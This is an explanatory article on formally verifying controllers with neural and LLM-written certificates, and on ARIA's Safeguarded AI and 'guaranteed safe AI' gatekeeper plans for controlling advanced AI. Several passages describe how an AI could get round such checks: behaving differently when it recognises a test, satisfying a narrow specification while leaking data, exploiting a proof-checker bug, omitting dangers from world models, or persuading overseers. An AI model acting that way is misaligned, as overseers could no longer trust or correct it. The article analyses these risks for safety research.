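| Four small systems, two of them with two control limits | 2 | 100% | Formal proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 100% | Formal proof |
| Two aircraft models and a drone moving in a plane | 6 | 100% | Search found no counterexample |
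| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | 100% | Simulated runs all reached the target |

For the systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN finished in three to four seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours. α,β-CROWN took 21 hours for the cart and pole. For the planar drone, it took 58 hours to prove a weaker result, that a run starting in a certain set never leaves that set.

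For the three-dimensional drone, more than a million simulated runs reached the target, but longer searches often found states that violated the certificate's conditions. The controller may still be stable, because these violations show only that the certificate is flawed. When the first stage was tested alone on the cart and the planar drone, every simulated run succeeded, but the search found counterexamples every time.

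### Certificates written by a language model

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write certificates as ordinary formulas instead of training networks, and it also wrote a formula for the controller where a system needed one. Their tool, LLM2Cert, turns each certificate into separate conditions and sends them to SMT solvers or to Lean. A counterexample or a failed proof goes back to the language model, which can propose up to five candidates.

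In one task, a system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed

> *B*(*x*) = 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂²

At the start, *B* is at least 0.64. Every point in the unsafe circle is more than 1.8 from the origin, so *B* is below −2 there. The remaining condition is that *B* rises wherever it equals zero. This condition involved a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time. The language model then wrote a Lean proof that *B* rises there at a rate of at least 0.3, and the proof passed on the third attempt.

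LLM2Cert proved 81 of 105 systems (77.1%). Without feedback, the model's first proposals would have proved 63.

| Group of systems | Proved |
|---|---|
| Taken from earlier work | 66 of 80 |
| Harder versions of those systems | 7 of 11 |
| New systems with five to ten variables | 8 of 14 |

The solvers and Lean were good at different problems. Given the 81 successful certificates, SMT solvers alone proved all 41 for systems that used only polynomials, typically in seconds, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean alone proved 34 of those 40, taking more than ten minutes each on average.

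LLM2Cert proved 38 of the 49 systems that the neural certificate tool Fossil 2.0 could also handle. Fossil proved eight under its own conditions, but only five of these passed when Cao and colleagues required exact conditions everywhere, including near the target. Short formulas seem much easier to prove than networks. But the controllers in this benchmark were formulas or part of the given system, so the results do not show how well a language model could certify an existing neural network controller.

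Of the 24 runs that ended without a usable proof, six produced no readable candidate, and most of the others ran out of time or ended with an unusable proof.

### When the loop is guaranteed to end

Abate and colleagues cannot guarantee that their loop ends. A network's weights can take infinitely many values, and each counterexample may exclude only a few of them, whereas a protocol sketch on a finite instance has finitely many behaviours to rule out. A suitable certificate also may not exist for that network or system.

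The loop can be made to end if the certificate depends on its parameters in a simple way. In the two-variable example, the counterexample *x* = 3, *y* = 2 requires 18 − 8*k* < 0, so it rules out every *k* up to 2.25. A counterexample at *x* = 99.9, *y* = 2 is far more useful for pruning because it rules out every *k* up to about 2,495.

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to certificates of the form *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a table of numbers. For any fixed state, the requirement that *V* decrease is linear in *P*, so each counterexample rules out every table on one side of a flat plane in the space of possible tables. The learner proposes a table near the centre of the remaining space, so that each counterexample removes a substantial part of it. The verifier returns the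 state that violates the requirement most.

With *n* state variables, this cutting-plane method needs at most on the order of *n*³/*r*² checks, where *r* is the radius of a ball of valid tables. The bound is very large if the valid tables occupy a tiny region, and the method may never end if there are none. It requires a fixed controller and a system made of linear pieces. For one system with two variables and a network with three layers of ten neurons, it found a certificate in ten rounds and about ten seconds of solver time.

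Chen and colleagues note that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had already used cutting planes to guarantee termination for continuous-time systems. Neither guarantee extends to certificates that are themselves neural networks, because adjusting one weight can change *V* in complicated ways and a counterexample no longer makes a flat cut.

### What the proofs assume

All these proofs depend on the equations for the system. The controller *u* = −2*x* stabilizes the system from every starting state if d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, but not if the real system follows d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u* + *x*³. Mandal and colleagues used a linear approximation of orbital motion, so their proof applies to that approximation.

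Small model errors do not always invalidate a proof. If an unmodelled force adds 0.1 to d*x*/d*t* in the hand-checked example, the system settles at 0.1 instead of 0, so the Lyapunov proof no longer holds. The barrier proof still holds, because *Ḃ* at the boundary falls only from 4 to about 3.7 at worst. A certificate with a large margin can remain valid when the model is imperfect, and training could require such a margin.

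Stability also depends on how often the controller updates its output. The hand calculation assumes that it reacts continuously. If it instead updates every *h* seconds and holds its output in between, *x* is multiplied by 2 − *e*<sup>*h*</sup> from one update to the next. With an update every second, this factor is −0.72 and the system still settles. With an update every 1.5 seconds, the factor is −2.48 and *x* swings further from the target each time.

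The solvers usually reason about exact numbers, while a computer running the controller rounds them. The spacecraft certificate has to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, which is about the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1. Rounding in the controller could cancel a decrease that small. When the solver dReal reports no counterexample, none exists, but a counterexample it does report may violate only a slightly altered version of the condition, not the original.

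The region just around the target often needs separate treatment, because *V̇* is close to zero there and tiny errors can change its sign. Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target, so their proof shows that every run enters this region and stays there, but not that it reaches the target. Chen and colleagues also leave out a small region, but the system is linear inside it, so a standard calculation completes the proof. The controlled system must also be able to rest at the target. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods, including the 2019 method Neural Lyapunov Control, did not ensure this, which makes their convergence guarantees unsound.

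Many physical systems are also subject to random disturbances. Abate describes certificates for these systems that need to decrease only on average and can bound the probability of success or failure. To handle larger systems, some newer work replaces the SMT solver with a statistical guarantee calculated from the training samples. This avoids the slowest step but leaves a small probability that the certificate is wrong.

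## Could this approach make advanced AI systems safe?

The proofs for the spacecraft and the cart each covered one small controller and one set of equations. Some researchers want to use the same arrangement, in which a checker accepts or rejects what an untrusted system proposes, for AI systems that may become more capable than the people overseeing them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) begins its case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testing also reveals little about a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

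### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces evidence that others can audit.

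For the water tank, the world model was the limits on flow, the specification included the rule that the tank must never overflow or run dry, and the verifier was the algorithm that solved the safety game. "Safety" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of formal methods because it covers any essential requirement, including liveness properties.

The strongest form of guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker form is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate that converges to such a limit as computation continues, so it may still be wrong when someone relies on it. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should allow more behaviors than can really occur, so that any error is on the cautious side.

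A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the model. If the probability of harm is at most δ when the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability ε, then

> probability of harm ≤ δ + ε

If a proof shows that harm has a one-in-a-million chance in the model, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall chance of harm could still be as high as about 1%. Once the proven chance is much smaller than the chance of such an omission, a better proof barely lowers this limit, and only a better model can lower it much further.

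### Accepting a proof from a system nobody trusts

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A short paragraph was enough to confirm the lock's inductive invariant, while IC3Syn needed over an hour to find one for MongoDB's protocol. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), base a plan for controlling advanced AI on this difference:

1. People state what a program must and must not do.
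2. A powerful AI system writes the program, together with a formal proof that it meets the requirements.
3. A short, trusted program checks every step of the proof.
4. The program runs only if the proof passes.

The AI system's motives make no difference to the third step. If the logic and the checker are sound, no system, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues similarly that, in everyday software, it does not matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof checking to neural networks by having AI extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

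The argument is sound, but checking guarantees only the properties stated in the specification. A deceptive system cannot fake the proof, but it can choose among all the programs that satisfy the requirements. If the specification for an averaging program covers only the result, a program that also sends its inputs to a stranger could pass. To prevent this, the specification has to forbid it, or the program has to run without network access. The checking software also has to be correct. Some DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs relied on a bug in the software around Lean, which shows that checking can fail even when no system is trying to deceive anyone.

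### The original Safeguarded AI plan

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an autonomous AI system act only within limits that people had agreed for a particular use. AI would do most of the work:

1. Frontier models help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with a specification. People audit both.
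2. A training process turns a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify.
3. Other models search for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below a set limit.
4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, checks the resulting certificate.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a certificate as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. This definition covers more than Lyapunov and barrier functions.

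Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to outperform existing methods there. The larger aim was political. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, rival developers could rationally agree to follow a safe route if it took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

### What the programme changed

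By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had also set aside £18 million for one non-profit to develop the machine learning, but cancelled that part later in 2025, shortly before the deadline to apply. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

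ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems but let existing projects finish. The team on one of these projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. Nora Ammann became the programme's director, and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role.

Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million into open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents build models and proofs. It largely gives up the political aim, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now tries to make society more resilient instead. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that progress in AI has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. This is a serious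 problem for the original plan, because a gatekeeper cannot restrain anyone who runs a powerful model without one.

By early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is still inviting proposals from teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each verified system. The attacks are useful because an attacker does not have to respect the proof's assumptions. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge these projects.

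### Is there an adequate model of the world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification works on systems with complete symbolic rules, which are rarely available for the real world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules from which a prover could deduce the effects of an AI system's actions. Even with them, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson therefore doubts that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term.

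Supporters claim a proof only about a model of the world. An incomplete model can still be useful, as the flow limits for the water tank were. The same approach could work for many engineered systems. But a cautious model of a whole society would have to allow so many outcomes that a verifier could probably prove almost nothing useful about it.

Ammann also wants software that compares observations with the model while the system runs, as a shield can. For physical systems, the plan describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that share one certificate. The monitor could detect a leak in the tank and hand control to the backup. This helps if the fault develops slowly and a safe fallback exists, but some harms are irreversible by the time anyone observes them.

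Dickson's objection therefore applies most strongly to the broadest goals, such as proving that an AI system will not help to cause a pandemic, and least to software, which follows exact rules. ARIA's stated reasons for moving the programme to cybersecurity are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, but cybersecurity is also where adequate models are easiest to build.

### What if nobody can define the harm?

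The tank's specification takes one line, but "do not harm people" is much harder to express formally. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical definitions exist. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or checking a system against several specifications in case one is wrong.

Ammann gives the example of limiting how much an AI system can raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Suppose a power grid has a 2% chance of a major blackout each year without the system. A specification could require that the system add no more than 0.1 percentage points to that risk. The system is then not held responsible for blackouts that would have happened anyway, but the world model has to predict what would happen both with and without it.

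Persuasion is harder still to prevent, because a checker would need a formal account of which arguments mislead people, and there is no agreed account. An AI system could convince people of something false or make them act against their own interests. Dalrymple would therefore avoid taking moral or political arguments from the most powerful system at all. People would settle the specification beforehand with the help of weaker AI, and the powerful system could only submit a controller with a proof that it meets that specification. The specification would also penalise controllers for pushing the world away from the course it would otherwise have taken. The model would treat human behaviour as highly uncertain, so that a plan could not rely on steering people.

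Critics reply that any useful action changes what people do. It remains unclear how to measure that change so that a system can run a power grid but not a propaganda campaign. Someone must also choose the acceptable risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to collective deliberation. A proof cannot settle disagreements over what to specify, and Ammann includes research on how groups with conflicting preferences could agree on a specification.

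### Can the checking scale?

State explosion already limits checks of protocols with four nodes, and a model of a national power grid would have vastly more states. Dalrymple accepts that existing model-checking methods will probably not scale well. Dalrymple proposes letting AI guide the search for a proof that could combine many kinds of argument instead of listing states, and building large world models from smaller parts that people and programs can analyse separately. Dalrymple thinks the truly hard problem is finding a good way to combine those parts.

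A verifier can also group similar states into blocks and assume the worst case within each block. This lets it prove limits even for a model with infinitely many states, but the limits may be loose. Suppose the probability of failure at each step lies between 0.1% and 0.4%, depending on the state within a block. The verifier has to assume 0.4%, which gives a limit of 33% over 100 steps, although the true figure could be as low as 9.5%. If the specification allows 20%, the gatekeeper may reject a controller that is good enough. That mistake is wasteful, but it isn't dangerous unless people respond by bypassing the gatekeeper.

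AI-written proofs have made this plan more plausible than it was in 2024. But the evidence so far comes mainly from software and mathematics, where the subjects of the proofs already have exact definitions. Faster proof search does not create a world model where one is missing, although AI may also help to write it.

### Checking a program that an AI wrote

This claim has strong evidence and is the easiest of the three to support. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries and Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal's code are both about software that people use. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes how a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean proof language, used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

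That property is valuable, although a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything.

Some evidence suggests that such proofs are useful outside the model too. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The proofs covered the components rather than the whole systems that were attacked.

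### Checking a narrow controller

Verifying a controller in a modelled environment is harder, because the proof depends on physical equations as well as code. The shielded water tank and the spacecraft certificate show that this is possible for small systems. However, Li and colleagues did not get a valid certificate for the drone with twelve variables, and a power grid has far more variables. Ammann writes that an exact proof of stability may be out of reach for a neural network running a power grid. Those running the programme hope that trained certificates will be easier to find.

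The original Safeguarded AI plan was to test this claim on a valuable real system, but ARIA's change of direction has postponed the test. Ammann still intends to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

### Proving something about a general AI agent

A general agent can write code, talk to people and use new tools, so its specification would have to cover an open-ended range of actions. The world model would have to include the people the agent deals with. The agent is also far harder to analyse than the spacecraft controller, which had 40 neurons, whereas even a small language model has billions of parameters.

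The evidence that this approach could make advanced AI systems safe consists mostly of definitions and research plans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes what a guarantee would require but does not present a verified general agent. ARIA is still funding theory in this area, including a project led by Alessandro Abate on the formal certification of AI agents in the world.

Proving properties of the agent's surroundings may be more practical. A verified container could guarantee that an agent cannot open a network connection or read certain files, whatever the agent is trying to do. The container is an ordinary program, so the methods that work for software apply to it. The container would not stop the agent from giving harmful advice through a channel deliberately left open.

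Gatekeepers also require some trust in the AI that builds them. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it cannot detect that an AI system left an important danger out of the world model. People have to find that omission, and another AI system helping them may miss the same danger. Ammann accepts that the value of AI in this work depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
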